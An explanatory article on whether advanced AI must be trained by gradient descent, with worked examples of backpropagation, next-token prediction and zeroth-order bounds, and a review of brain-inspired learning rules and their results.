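# Whether advanced AI must be trained by gradient descent, and what a statistical prediction machine can achieve

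## What gradient descent and a prediction machine are

Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by gradient descent, a procedure that makes many small corrections, each in the direction that reduces the network's errors fastest. Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, spend a long first stage of training learning to predict the next piece of a text.

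These facts have led to two disputes. The first is whether advanced AI has to come from gradient descent or could come from another kind of optimisation. The second is whether a machine trained on statistical prediction can be intelligent, and what its limits are.

### A gradient step by hand

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion of them and was trained on text split into over 15 trillion pieces (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Two parameters are enough to show how training works.

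A model might predict a number from an input x by the rule w·x + b, where w and b are its parameters. In its two training examples, the right answer is 3 when x is 1 and 5 when x is 2. If w starts at 1 and b at 0, the model predicts 1 for the first example and 2 for the second.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on the training data. Here it can be the average of the squared errors. The errors are −2 and −3, so their squares are 4 and 9, and the loss is 6.5.

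The gradient is the list of slopes, one per parameter, of how the loss changes as that parameter changes. By calculus, the slope for w with this loss is the average of 2 × error × x, which is −8, and the slope for b is the average of 2 × error, which is −5. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter a little lowers the loss, and raising w lowers it faster.

Gradient descent now multiplies each parameter's slope by a small number, called the step size or learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and b becomes 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

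| x | Right answer | Prediction before | Error before | Prediction after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4.1 | −0.9 |

The loss has fallen from 6.5 to 0.65. Training repeats the step from the new values, and the parameters gradually approach w = 2 and b = 1, where the loss is zero.

Too large a step size can increase the loss. With 0.5 in place of 0.1, the same gradient moves the parameters to w = 5 and b = 2.5, far past the best values, and the loss jumps to 38.25. The University of British Columbia tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026) gives the classical rule that the loss is guaranteed to fall if the step size is below 2/L, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change. In the example, L is about 6.85, so the safe limit is about 0.29. For neural networks, L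 has no finite value over the whole range of parameters, so the rule gives no usable limit, and practitioners mostly find a step size by trying several.

The tutorial traces gradient descent to an 1847 paper by Cauchy. Large-scale training uses a variant called stochastic gradient descent, because averaging the slopes over billions of examples before every step would take far too much computation. This variant estimates the gradient from one random example, or a small batch, before each step. Adam and AdamW are based on it and adjust the step for each parameter separately.

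### Where the gradient comes from

With two parameters, a person can work out the slopes on paper. A deep network passes its input through many layers, and a parameter in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation is the usual algorithm for computing the exact gradient for such a network. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each parameter affects the loss.

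Backpropagation only computes the gradient, which gradient descent then uses to update the parameters. People often confuse the two, and a standard textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville warns against doing so. The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) repeats the warning and finds the same confusion in a survey of methods for computing derivatives.

The method for computing the gradient and the method for using it can be changed independently. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that a gradient from backpropagation can be used in plain gradient descent, Adam, methods that also use curvature, or methods that sample parameter values at random. There are also ways to get slopes without a backward pass. The simplest is to change one parameter slightly and measure the change in the loss. In the example,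 raising w from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 6.5 to 6.42025, which gives an estimated slope of −7.975, close to the true −8. This finite-difference method is less accurate than backpropagation and needs a separate trial for every parameter.

*Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) describes a more refined version. The method picks a random direction in which to move all the parameters together, computes the exact slope of the loss along that direction during an ordinary forward run of the network, and multiplies the direction by that slope. The result, called a forward gradient, is a crude estimate of the true gradient, but the paper proves that these estimates average out to the true gradient.

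The two-parameter model shows why. Suppose two coin flips set the direction, so that each parameter moves by +1 or −1. If both move up, the slope along the direction is −8 − 5 = −13 and the forward gradient is (−13, −13). If w moves up and b moves down, the slope is −8 + 5 = −3 and the forward gradient is (−3, +3). The other two outcomes reverse these directions and give the same two forward gradients. The average is (−8, −5), the same as the gradient from before.

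Baydin and colleagues trained a range of networks this way. They removed backpropagation, but every update was still a step of gradient descent, made with a noisy estimate of the gradient. Many proposals described as "gradient-free" are of this kind, or close to it, so they are weak evidence that AI can do without gradient descent. Evolution strategies go further and do not compute exact slopes at all. They try many random changes to the parameters and move towards those that score best.

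### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given all the text before it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

The usual loss for next-token prediction is cross-entropy. For a single prediction it is −ln p, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss is zero when the right token has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability nears zero. Training averages the loss over every position in the text. After "So long and thanks for all", the same model gives "the" a probability of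 0.77, for a loss of 0.26, so if the text continues with "all the", the average over the two positions is 0.54. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that occurred more probable.

Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position. The standard name for this is self-supervised training (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025).

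On average, cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that in some context "all" follows half the time and "the" the other half. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives "all" 0.9 and "the" 0.1 has a low loss when "all" follows but a high loss when "the" does, and averages 1.20. No model could average below 0.69 here because the text itself varies, so even a perfect language model would have a loss above zero.

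To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Always picking the most probable token gives the same output every time. Sampling makes the output vary, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The model's parameters stay fixed during this process. A model can still learn a new task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but Jurafsky and Martin stress that this involves no gradient step, and the effect is gone when the conversation ends.

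### Pretraining, post-training and architecture

Pretraining a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues text. That is often different from doing what a user wants. In one early failure that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a model prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

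Post-training is meant to fix this. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which is still next-token prediction with the same loss, but on a collection of instructions with good responses. Developers then use pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred kind more probable. Next they use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the system on a score for what it does, often on problems whose answers a program can check. In one textbook problem, a man feeds birds one cup of seed a day through December, January and February, and the model has to work out how much seed he needs. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. If the answer is 90 cups, training makes similar responses more probable.

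This last stage has no reference text, so there is no correct next token at each position. The score applies to the whole response. The objective is therefore no longer prediction, although the updates usually still come from gradient descent.

The loss and the optimiser do not determine the model's architecture, which is the fixed form of the computation that uses the parameters. In the worked example the architecture was w·x + b, a straight line, and no training method can make a straight line pass through 1, 4 and 9 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Most current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers that can draw on the earlier tokens. Recurrent networks instead carry a running state along the text, and several newer designs, such as state space models, do something similar. The same loss and optimiser can train any of them. A limit on what a trained system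 can do may therefore come from its architecture and have little to do with gradient descent or prediction.

### What "necessary" could mean

The claim that gradient descent is necessary for advanced AI is hard to defend if it means that no other method could produce such a system even in principle. A network's behavior depends on the values of its parameters, not on how they were found. In the example, algebra gives w = 2 and b = 1 directly, and random guessing would eventually come close. Guessing is impractical for a large network, because even if each of 405 billion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 405 billion combinations.

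A more serious claim is that no other method can reach the same result with a practical amount of computation. Researchers can test this, at least partly, by measuring how much computation other methods use and how that amount grows with network size.

The weakest claim is that the first advanced systems will come from gradient descent because the field has its tools and experience there, though perhaps other methods would also be practical. There is decent evidence for this. Baydin and colleagues note that until recently every major software framework for machine learning was built around the backward pass. The UBC tutorial describes how hard it has been to displace AdamW, even with close relatives. In one track of a 2024 competition, only one method beat the AdamW baseline, and it was AdamW with different step sizes. New optimisers do sometimes succeed, and the tutorial counts Muon, which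 grew partly out of online speed contests, as one of them. But Muon uses gradients too, and a method that didn't would be harder to get adopted. This evidence reflects engineering habits and investment, and doesn't prove that nothing else can work.

### What "prediction machine" could mean

The phrase "prediction machine" is just as loose. If it describes the training objective, it fits a base model well but fits a model after reinforcement learning only in part. If it describes how the model produces output, one token at a time from a probability distribution, it fits nearly every language model in use, whatever its training. It may also refer to the whole deployed system, which can include hidden instructions, a search engine, a calculator and a program that runs the model in a loop.

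Much of the disagreement over the phrase comes from confusing these. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in The Argument, disputes the claim that chatbots merely guess the next word. Its writer asked the base version of GPT-2, a small early model, who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with invented history. She argues that today's assistants answer such questions because of everything developers do after pretraining. A reader commented that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that post-training only shifts the probabilities.

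Both can be right, since the columnist is talking about the objective and the reader about how the output is produced. She also points out that a model can write deliberately improbable text on request, but this is consistent with the reader's view, because surprising words are the probable continuation once the request is in the context. They do disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from post-training. She credits it with almost all of the model's intelligent behaviour, while he says almost all of the information was in the base model, and neither offers a measurement.

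Jurafsky and Martin describe an agent as a language model whose possible outputs include actions, such as a search. A surrounding program carries out the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues predicting from there. Jurafsky and Martin still regard this as token prediction, which is correct for the model itself. But a system with a calculator can reliably multiply large numbers even if its model cannot. An argument about what a predictor can compute on its own therefore needs further steps before it applies to the deployed system.

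### Two separate disputes

A person can answer yes to one of the two disputed questions and no to the other. Someone may think that gradient descent is indispensable but that predicting text is a dead end, and so want to use gradient descent on a different objective, such as success at tasks in a real or simulated world. Someone else may think that prediction is enough for intelligence and that the optimiser hardly matters, because any method that lowers cross-entropy far enough would work. The oldest language models, n-gram models, are statistical prediction machines that need no gradient descent. They predict the next word from counts of how often words have followed one another in a body of text.

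## The case that large systems need gradients

The practical case for gradient descent is that it uses compute efficiently. Even for a network with billions of parameters, backpropagation finds the slope of the loss for every parameter with about as much computation as running the network a few times. Zeroth-order methods, which use only values of the loss, get one number from each run.

### All the slopes for the price of a few runs

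For a network with d parameters, the finite-difference method takes d + 1 runs to find all the slopes. But a full gradient requires at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed for the loss, whatever the value of d. This is the cheap gradient principle, which the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls "one of the pillars of modern machine learning". Until the 1980s it seemed almost obvious that a full gradient had to take about d times as much computation as the loss, according to Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a version of the principle in 1983, and *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces the observation to Phil Wolfe in 1982 and to later work by Andreas Griewank.

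For example, a program can multiply 2, 3, 4 and 5 by computing 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24, then 24 × 5 = 120. The backward pass starts with the last multiplication, where the slope for the 5 is 24 and the slope for the 24 is 5. The 24 came from 6 × 4, so the slope for the 4 is 5 × 6 = 30 and the slope for the 6 is 5 × 4 = 20. The 6 came from 2 × 3, so the slope for the 2 is 20 × 3 = 60 and the slope for the 3 is 20 × 2 = 40.

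Each step of the backward pass reuses a slope the program has already worked out. For a product of 1,000 numbers, the forward calculation takes 999 multiplications and the backward pass takes another 1,996. Computing all 1,000 slopes separately, by multiplying the other 999 numbers together each time, would take 998,000.

A neural network is also a long series of simple operations, so the same method works. Estimates of the multiple vary, partly because people count different operations. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a guaranteed maximum of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives about 4 to 5.

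The backward pass needs a lot of memory because it uses the intermediate results of the forward run. Engineers can save memory by storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest, but this takes more time. The backward pass also requires the whole calculation to be a known series of operations with slopes that are easy to compute. If the loss depends on a physical measurement, or on someone else's simulator that the developer can't look inside, the developer can't run a backward pass through that step.

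Second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes as each parameter moves, take much more computation than the gradient. With d parameters, there are d² of them, and the standard bound for computing them all is about d times the computation needed for the loss. Gasnikov and colleagues argue that this is why gradient-based methods became the main tool for problems with very many variables.

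### What random perturbation costs

A zeroth-order method can change all the parameters together in a random direction and measure what happens to the loss. In the version that Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, analyse, a coin flip for each parameter decides whether it moves up or down by a tiny amount ε. The program runs the network with these changes, then runs it again with every change reversed. If θ is the list of parameters, z is the list of +1s and −1s from the coin flips, and L is the loss, the estimate of the gradient is

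z × [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

and the method averages this over n random directions. It is almost the same as the forward gradient of Baydin and colleagues, except that the slope along each direction is measured and not computed exactly.

Like forward gradients, these estimates average out to the true gradient when ε is small, but a single estimate is inaccurate. It gives each parameter its own slope, with the slope of every other parameter randomly added or subtracted. This interference gets worse as the number of parameters grows. Chaubard and colleagues prove that for small ε, the expected squared length of the error is about (d − 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient.

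The two-parameter model from earlier gives a check. Its gradient was (−8, −5), and moving both parameters up gave an estimate of (−13, −13), which is off by (−5, −8). The squared length of the error is 25 + 64 = 89, the same as the squared length of the gradient. The other direction gives an error of the same length, so the relative error is 1, as the formula predicts for d = 2 and n = 1.

Chaubard and colleagues use 64 directions in their main experiments. For a billion parameters, that gives a relative error of about 15.6 million. The error is typically as long as the gradient multiplied by the square root of that number, or about 3,950 times as long. Reducing the relative error to 1, where the error is still as long as the gradient, would take about a billion directions, or two billion runs. If computing a gradient by backpropagation takes as much compute as five runs, this would take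 400 million times as much.

| Method, for a billion parameters | Cost in runs of the network | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | About 5 | 0, apart from rounding |
| 64 random directions | 128 | 15.6 million |
| A billion random directions | 2 billion | 1 |
| One parameter at a time | 1 billion | Close to 0 |

A noisy gradient estimate can still be useful if the steps are small, because the errors of successive steps partly cancel. Under the assumption behind the classical step-size rule, an estimate with relative error V requires a step 1 + V times smaller than an exact gradient would allow, and the guaranteed progress per step shrinks by the same factor. With 64 directions, matching the guaranteed progress of one exact step would take about 15.6 million steps. Using more directions allows larger steps, but each step then takes more runs, and the total stays at about two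 billion runs unless the number of directions is close to a billion.

The number of directions needed to keep the relative error fixed grows in proportion to d, and each run takes more computation in a larger network. Chaubard and colleagues conclude that the computation per step grows as the square of the network's size.

Their measurements on small language models fit the formula. Doubling the number of directions halved the variance of the estimates. They also gave four equal parts of a model separate losses, which cut d for each estimate to a quarter. On a fixed objective, this reduced the error by a factor of 4.02, compared with a predicted 4.00.

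### What no zeroth-order method can do

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) proved in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that, at least in one setting, there is a limit to how much any method can get out of each run. They assume that the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no local dips where a method could get stuck. At each step, the method receives the loss on a new random example for two choices of the parameters.

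In this setting, methods that use the gradient need about 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the lowest possible loss, where ε now stands for accuracy. Methods that use only pairs of loss values need about d/ε². For an accuracy of 0.01 and a billion parameters, that is roughly 10 trillion steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

The proof uses a loss that depends on a hidden random sign for each parameter, and no method can get a low loss without finding most of the signs. A noisy pair of loss values gives only a little information about all the signs together, whereas a noisy gradient gives some about each one. Duchi and colleagues also point out that if each component of the gradient took as much computation as one evaluation of the loss, the two approaches would need the same amount. Gradients therefore have the advantage in this lower bound only because of the cheap gradient principle.

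Neural network training is more generous than this setting in one respect. A program can evaluate the loss on the same batch of data as often as it likes, without new noise, and Gasnikov and colleagues warn that the 2013 bound doesn't carry over directly to exact values. Two results from 2026 do cover exact values:

- For convex losses with bounded slopes, *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) finds that the number of evaluations needed rises from about d/ε² at moderate accuracy to about d² at high accuracy.
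- For smooth convex losses, Gasnikov and colleagues report a preprint, which shares several authors with their survey, showing that zeroth-order methods need about d times as many evaluations as the best gradient methods need gradients. The penalty is smaller at very high accuracy, but the lower bound there is still about d² evaluations, or a billion billion for a billion parameters.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, but the bound still applies to any method that has to handle every smooth loss, because that class includes the smooth convex losses.

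More importantly, these are worst-case results. A particular network's loss may be much easier to minimise than the worst function in its class. In the construction by Duchi and colleagues, every parameter matters equally, which need not be true of a network. Even within convex optimisation, knowing more about the solution can help. Gasnikov and colleagues report that if the sizes of the parameters at the solution add up to no more than a known total, the penalty falls from about d to about √d, or about 32,000 for a billion parameters.

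The bounds also assume that the method uses only the loss. A local learning rule changes each connection using signals available at that connection, so it can use more than one number from each run. The bounds don't apply to such rules, or to brains if brains learn that way.

### The record of failed alternatives

Quintin Pope, who works on AI alignment, made an argument from experience in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a 2023 reply to a podcast interview. By Pope's account, Yudkowsky thought that current methods would fall short but that investment in AI might produce something that worked really well. Pope listed eleven ambitious approaches that had already been tried and wrote, "Mostly, these don't work very well." In his view, the current approach leads because it has given the best results so far, despite a lot of effort to find a better one.

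This is decent evidence that the current approach is hard to beat, but much weaker evidence that AI needs gradients. Only one item on the list, training networks with algorithms inspired by biological neurons, is clearly an attempt to replace the usual way of training. Letting networks edit their own weights might count as another. Several of the rest use gradients, including second-order corrections to gradient descent and gradient descent over whole learning curves. The list includes simulated evolution as a way to find architectures, whose weights must still be trained, but not evolution strategies for training the weights. Three more items involve language models that rewrite their training data or devise their own curriculum, and Pope counts one of these, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as a success. He gives no measurements for any of the eleven items.

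Some alternatives may also have done badly because the tools were built for backpropagation. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize the standard software for training across many machines, such as DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, on these grounds. These systems save memory by using extra computation or communication. This suits backpropagation, which needs a lot of memory, but not zeroth-order methods, which need little memory and a great deal of computation.

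Software designed for zeroth-order training could exploit some advantages of the method. Machines that share a random seed can each generate the same random direction, so they only have to exchange the measured slope, which is a single number, while gradient training may exchange billions. Machines would also be idle less often because they would have no backward pass to wait for.

Better software could help considerably, but it probably couldn't make up a factor of hundreds of millions. Hardware seems a weaker explanation for these methods' disadvantage, because they need only forward runs, which existing chips already perform for every deployed model. A lack of suitable tools may well explain why few people have tried zeroth-order training on large networks, but it doesn't explain the factor of d in the number of evaluations, which would be the same on any computer.

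### Whether the effective dimension is smaller

Liu and colleagues accept that the usual estimators' error grows with d and that this is a serious obstacle. But they call zeroth-order methods "underexplored, not underpowered", and blame much of the difficulty on perturbing every parameter separately. They recommend subspace methods, which make random changes only within the space spanned by a much smaller number of directions, r. The relative error then depends on r. With r = 1,000 and 64 perturbations, it is about 16, compared with 15.6 million before.

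However, this error covers only the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method discards the rest. If the subspace is random, 1,000 directions out of a billion contain on average one millionth of the gradient's squared length. This offsets the roughly million-fold gain in accuracy, so the guaranteed progress per run is about the same as without the subspace.

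A subspace therefore helps only if the loss has some special structure, such as a gradient that lies mostly in a few directions that the method can find with little computation. Liu and colleagues cite work suggesting that gradients in deep networks often have this kind of simple structure, and other work in which even random subspaces were effective in practice.

Alternatively, the loss may curve sharply in only a few directions and be nearly flat in the others. Random errors along the flat directions would then do little harm, and the penalty would depend on the number of sharply curved directions, even for a method that perturbs every parameter. Gasnikov and colleagues suggest this small "effective dimension" as one explanation for why random perturbation can fine-tune large language models at all, even though the worst-case bound on the penalty is about a billion. They stress that this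 is only a hypothesis.

Pope's essay contains evidence for the same idea. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting those parameters along only 40 directions. But they found the directions by analysing an ordinary run of gradient descent. The experiment shows that a few good directions can be enough, but it doesn't show whether a zeroth-order method could find them.

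Fine-tuning results are similarly limited as evidence, because fine-tuning starts from a network that gradient descent has already trained. Liu and colleagues say that work on zeroth-order training from scratch is mostly confined to small networks. They also found that only one of ten recent papers on zeroth-order methods fully dealt with the trade-off between accuracy and the number of runs. None included a comparison with forward gradients, which would show roughly the best result that simple perturbation could achieve. These gaps support calling the methods "underexplored". Whether they are also "not underpowered" depends largely on how small the effective dimension is when a large network starts from random parameters, and fine-tuning results can't settle that.

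## The case that another training method could replace gradient descent

People who think another method could replace gradient descent usually point to the human brain. Natural selection produced it through random mutation and unequal survival, without calculating gradients. Brains then learn from experience, and nobody has found a mechanism in them that works like exact backpropagation. They conclude that gradient descent isn't necessary in principle, and that engineers may not have found a better method yet.

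### What natural selection shows

Natural selection works somewhat like a zeroth-order method, because the only feedback on each variant is how well it survives and reproduces. The lower bounds for zeroth-order methods suggest that this should be extremely slow when there are many parameters to set, but the human genome is small. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it would fit in about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over a thousand times as much.

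The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify the strength of each one. It can only specify how the brain develops and learns, and experience has to set the strengths. Natural selection is therefore good evidence that a search without gradients can discover a powerful learning method, given hundreds of millions of years. It is much weaker evidence that such a search could set the weights of a large network directly, which is what evolution strategies attempt. Searching over programs is closer to what natural selection did.

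### The weight transport problem

A brain adjusts a huge number of connections within one lifetime, so it must have some practical way to learn. Backpropagation looks like a poor candidate, and a very small network shows why. Suppose a signal x reaches a hidden unit through a connection of strength u, and the unit's output reaches the network's output through a connection of strength v. The prediction is v·u·x, and the slope of the squared error with respect to u is 2 × error × v × x.

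The right change to the first connection therefore depends on v, the strength of the second. A computer can look v up in memory. But a neuron sends signals in one direction, so in a brain the error would have to return by a separate path, and the connections on that path would have to keep matching the forward connections as those changed. This is the weight transport problem, which Francis Crick and others raised in the 1980s.

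*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of how different kinds of neural network compute and learn, lists several more obstacles. Neurons communicate in all-or-nothing spikes, which have no well-defined slope. A brain would also have to store the intermediate results that the backward pass uses.

Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues replied to this kind of objection in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), arguing that the brain may approximate gradients without literally performing backpropagation. Feedback connections could nudge neurons' activity towards a better answer, and the difference between a neuron's activity with and without the nudge could serve as its error signal. Adjusting each connection would require only information from the two neurons it joins.

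This is still a hypothesis about brains, but it has become more plausible because researchers have found several learning rules that train artificial networks without exact backpropagation. The feedback may not have to reach every neuron directly. In *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026), Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues let error information spread locally through simulated spiking networks, much as some chemical signals spread through brain tissue. This improved learning on three tasks in networks with sparse feedback connections.

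### How the main local rules work

Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues published in 2016, avoids weight transport by sending the error back through fixed random connections that are independent of the forward ones. In the small network above, the update for u uses a fixed random number b in place of v.

In this example, x and the right answer are both 1, and training starts with u = 0.5, v = −0.5 and b = 1. With a step size of 0.1, training goes as follows.

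| Steps taken | u | v | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.38 | −0.28 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 1.01 | −0.18 | −0.18 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Because b and v have opposite signs, the first step moves u the wrong way, and the loss rises. But the update for v doesn't depend on any later connection, so it is correct from the start and increases v. By the third step v is positive, like b, and from then on the random feedback moves u in the right direction. The "alignment" in the name refers to the forward connection adapting to the feedback. A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the final error straight to every layer through random connections, so all the layers can update at once.

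Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, trains a network without a backward pass. It runs the network once on a real example, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "7", and once on a false one, such as the same picture with the label "3". Each layer has a score called its goodness, typically the sum of the squares of its units' activities. The layer changes its own weights to raise its goodness on the real example and lower it on the false one. It rescales its activities before passing them on, so that the next layer can't use that score to tell the two examples apart. To classify a new picture, the program tries every label and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

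In predictive coding, each layer's activity is predicted by a neighbouring layer. During training, the program fixes the input at one end of the network and the right answer at the other, then adjusts the activities in between to minimise the squared prediction errors. Each connection then changes in proportion to the activity on one side of it and the error on the other.

For example, let x and the right answer again be 1, with u = 0.5 and v = 1. An ordinary forward run would give the hidden unit an activity of 0.5. In predictive coding, the activity settles at 0.75, halfway between the 0.5 predicted from the input and the 1 that would produce the right answer. The errors at the hidden unit and the output are both 0.25, so the changes to u and v are proportional to 0.25 × 1 and 0.25 × 0.75, a ratio of 1.33. Backpropagation would give a ratio of 2. If the output error is given only a hundredth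 of the weight while the activities settle, the ratio becomes 1.98. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a proof that predictive coding matches backpropagation exactly in a limit of this kind.

Equilibrium propagation also lets the network settle, but twice, first with only the input fixed and then with a weak force pulling the output towards the right answer. The product of the activities at a connection's two ends can differ between the two settled states, and the connection changes in proportion to that difference.

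A single connection of strength 1, with an input of 2 and a right answer of 5, is enough to check this. The output first settles at 2, and with a pull of strength 0.01 it settles at 2.0588. The product of input and output rises from 4 to 4.1176, and dividing the increase by 0.01 gives 11.76. The exact slope is −12, so the connection would change by almost the same amount as in gradient descent. The match becomes exact as the pull shrinks to zero. The method's main drawbacks are that the network takes time to settle and must have a suitable energy function.

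Feedback alignment, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation are therefore ways to approximate the gradient of the final loss. They are better evidence for Lillicrap and colleagues' suggestion about the brain than for training without gradients. Forward-forward departs further from standard training, but each layer still follows the gradient of its own goodness score.

Some learning rules work without a gradient. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which biologists have observed in real neurons, also depends on which neuron fired first.

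### Results on images and in simulated worlds

The usual hard test for these rules is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, is much easier. The strongest results that Al Mubasher and Awad collected include these:

| Rule | Result | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | About a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet | – |
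| Weight Mirror, in which the feedback connections learn to match the forward ones | 23.4% error on ImageNet | 22.9% error |
| Forward-forward | 26.2% accuracy on ImageNet | 76.2% accuracy |
| Predictive coding | Matches backpropagation on CIFAR-10 with small networks | – |
| Equilibrium propagation | 11.7% error on CIFAR-10 | About 0.6 points lower |

Weight Mirror does best here because its feedback connections come to resemble the forward ones. The signal they carry is therefore close to the true gradient, which restores most of the gradient information that feedback alignment gave up. By contrast, a network of 6,400 excitatory neurons trained with spike timing alone reached 95%, but only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is easier than CIFAR-10.

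Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that the largest successes still come from methods that send some kind of error signal back through the network. They say they would change their minds if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet test, or on a GPT-type language model, with comparable compute, but they found no such result.

In *Diffusing Blame* (2026), Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained networks that obey a further biological constraint, Dale's principle. Under this principle, the outgoing connections of each neuron in a real brain are usually either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Their training rule assigns each hidden unit to one of the outputs and uses that output's error as the unit's learning signal, with no random feedback connections.

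On CIFAR-10, the method reached 61.7%, while direct feedback alignment reached 69.1%. Yamada and colleagues give no backpropagation score for this test, though they call their result "far from competitive" with gradient-based methods. The comparison with direct feedback alignment isn't quite equal, because that network could use connections of either sign. The method also depended heavily on subtracting each class's average error over the batch. Without this step, accuracy fell to 13.8%, not far above the 10% that guessing would give.

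The new method did better in reinforcement learning. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 5,494 on average, compared with 3,520 for backpropagation and 5,581 for direct feedback alignment. Its large lead over backpropagation, which uses exact gradients, may partly reflect how well that baseline was tuned. On Craftax, a more open-ended game, backpropagation led with 27.0, and the paper has two figures for the new method, 20.9 and 23.0. Even in these experiments, the learning signal started as an output error from a standard reinforcement learning objective.

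### Results on language models

Small image networks don't show what happens as models grow. In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, some with backpropagation and some with direct feedback alignment. For each method, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached with a given amount of compute.

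Direct feedback alignment trained the deeper layers, since it easily beat a baseline that trained only the top one. But it improved more slowly with scale than backpropagation, so the gap between them widens as models grow. On the fitted curves, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 15% with backpropagation and about 9% with direct feedback alignment.

Filipovich and colleagues reached this result despite making assumptions that favoured direct feedback alignment. Their version of it still used backpropagation within each block of layers, and they didn't count that computation. Even when they assumed that it took only a third as much compute as backpropagation for the same model and data, they found no amount of total compute at which it was the better choice. However, they tested only one alternative rule, which uses random feedback throughout.

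A more recent method has come much closer. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split a 24-layer transformer into two or four modules and passed no gradient between them. Each module except the last has a small extra head that predicts the next token from the module's output, and the module learns from that prediction's loss. The heads all use a copy of the final module's readout, the table of weights that turns an internal state into scores for tokens. The copy comes from the previous training step, so no module waits for the later ones.

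The table gives perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Backpropagation | Two modules | Four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

With two modules, perplexity was 3.6% above backpropagation's for the smallest model and 3.1% above for the largest. With four modules, the gap fell from 11.2% for the smallest model to 6.1% for the largest. Average accuracy on six other tests stayed within a point of backpropagation's. Each module could also discard its activations as soon as it had updated, so with a deeper model spread over eight chips, peak activation memory fell from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes, and training ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best standard schedule that Yin and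 colleagues measured.

This is strong evidence that a language model doesn't need one gradient that runs through the whole network, at least at this scale. It isn't evidence against gradients, because ordinary backpropagation trains all the layers within each module, and each module has at least six. Smaller modules would be a harder test, but they need more heads, and Yin and colleagues estimate that using eight modules would increase computation per token by 89% for the smallest model. Their models were also trained on only 15 billion tokens, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

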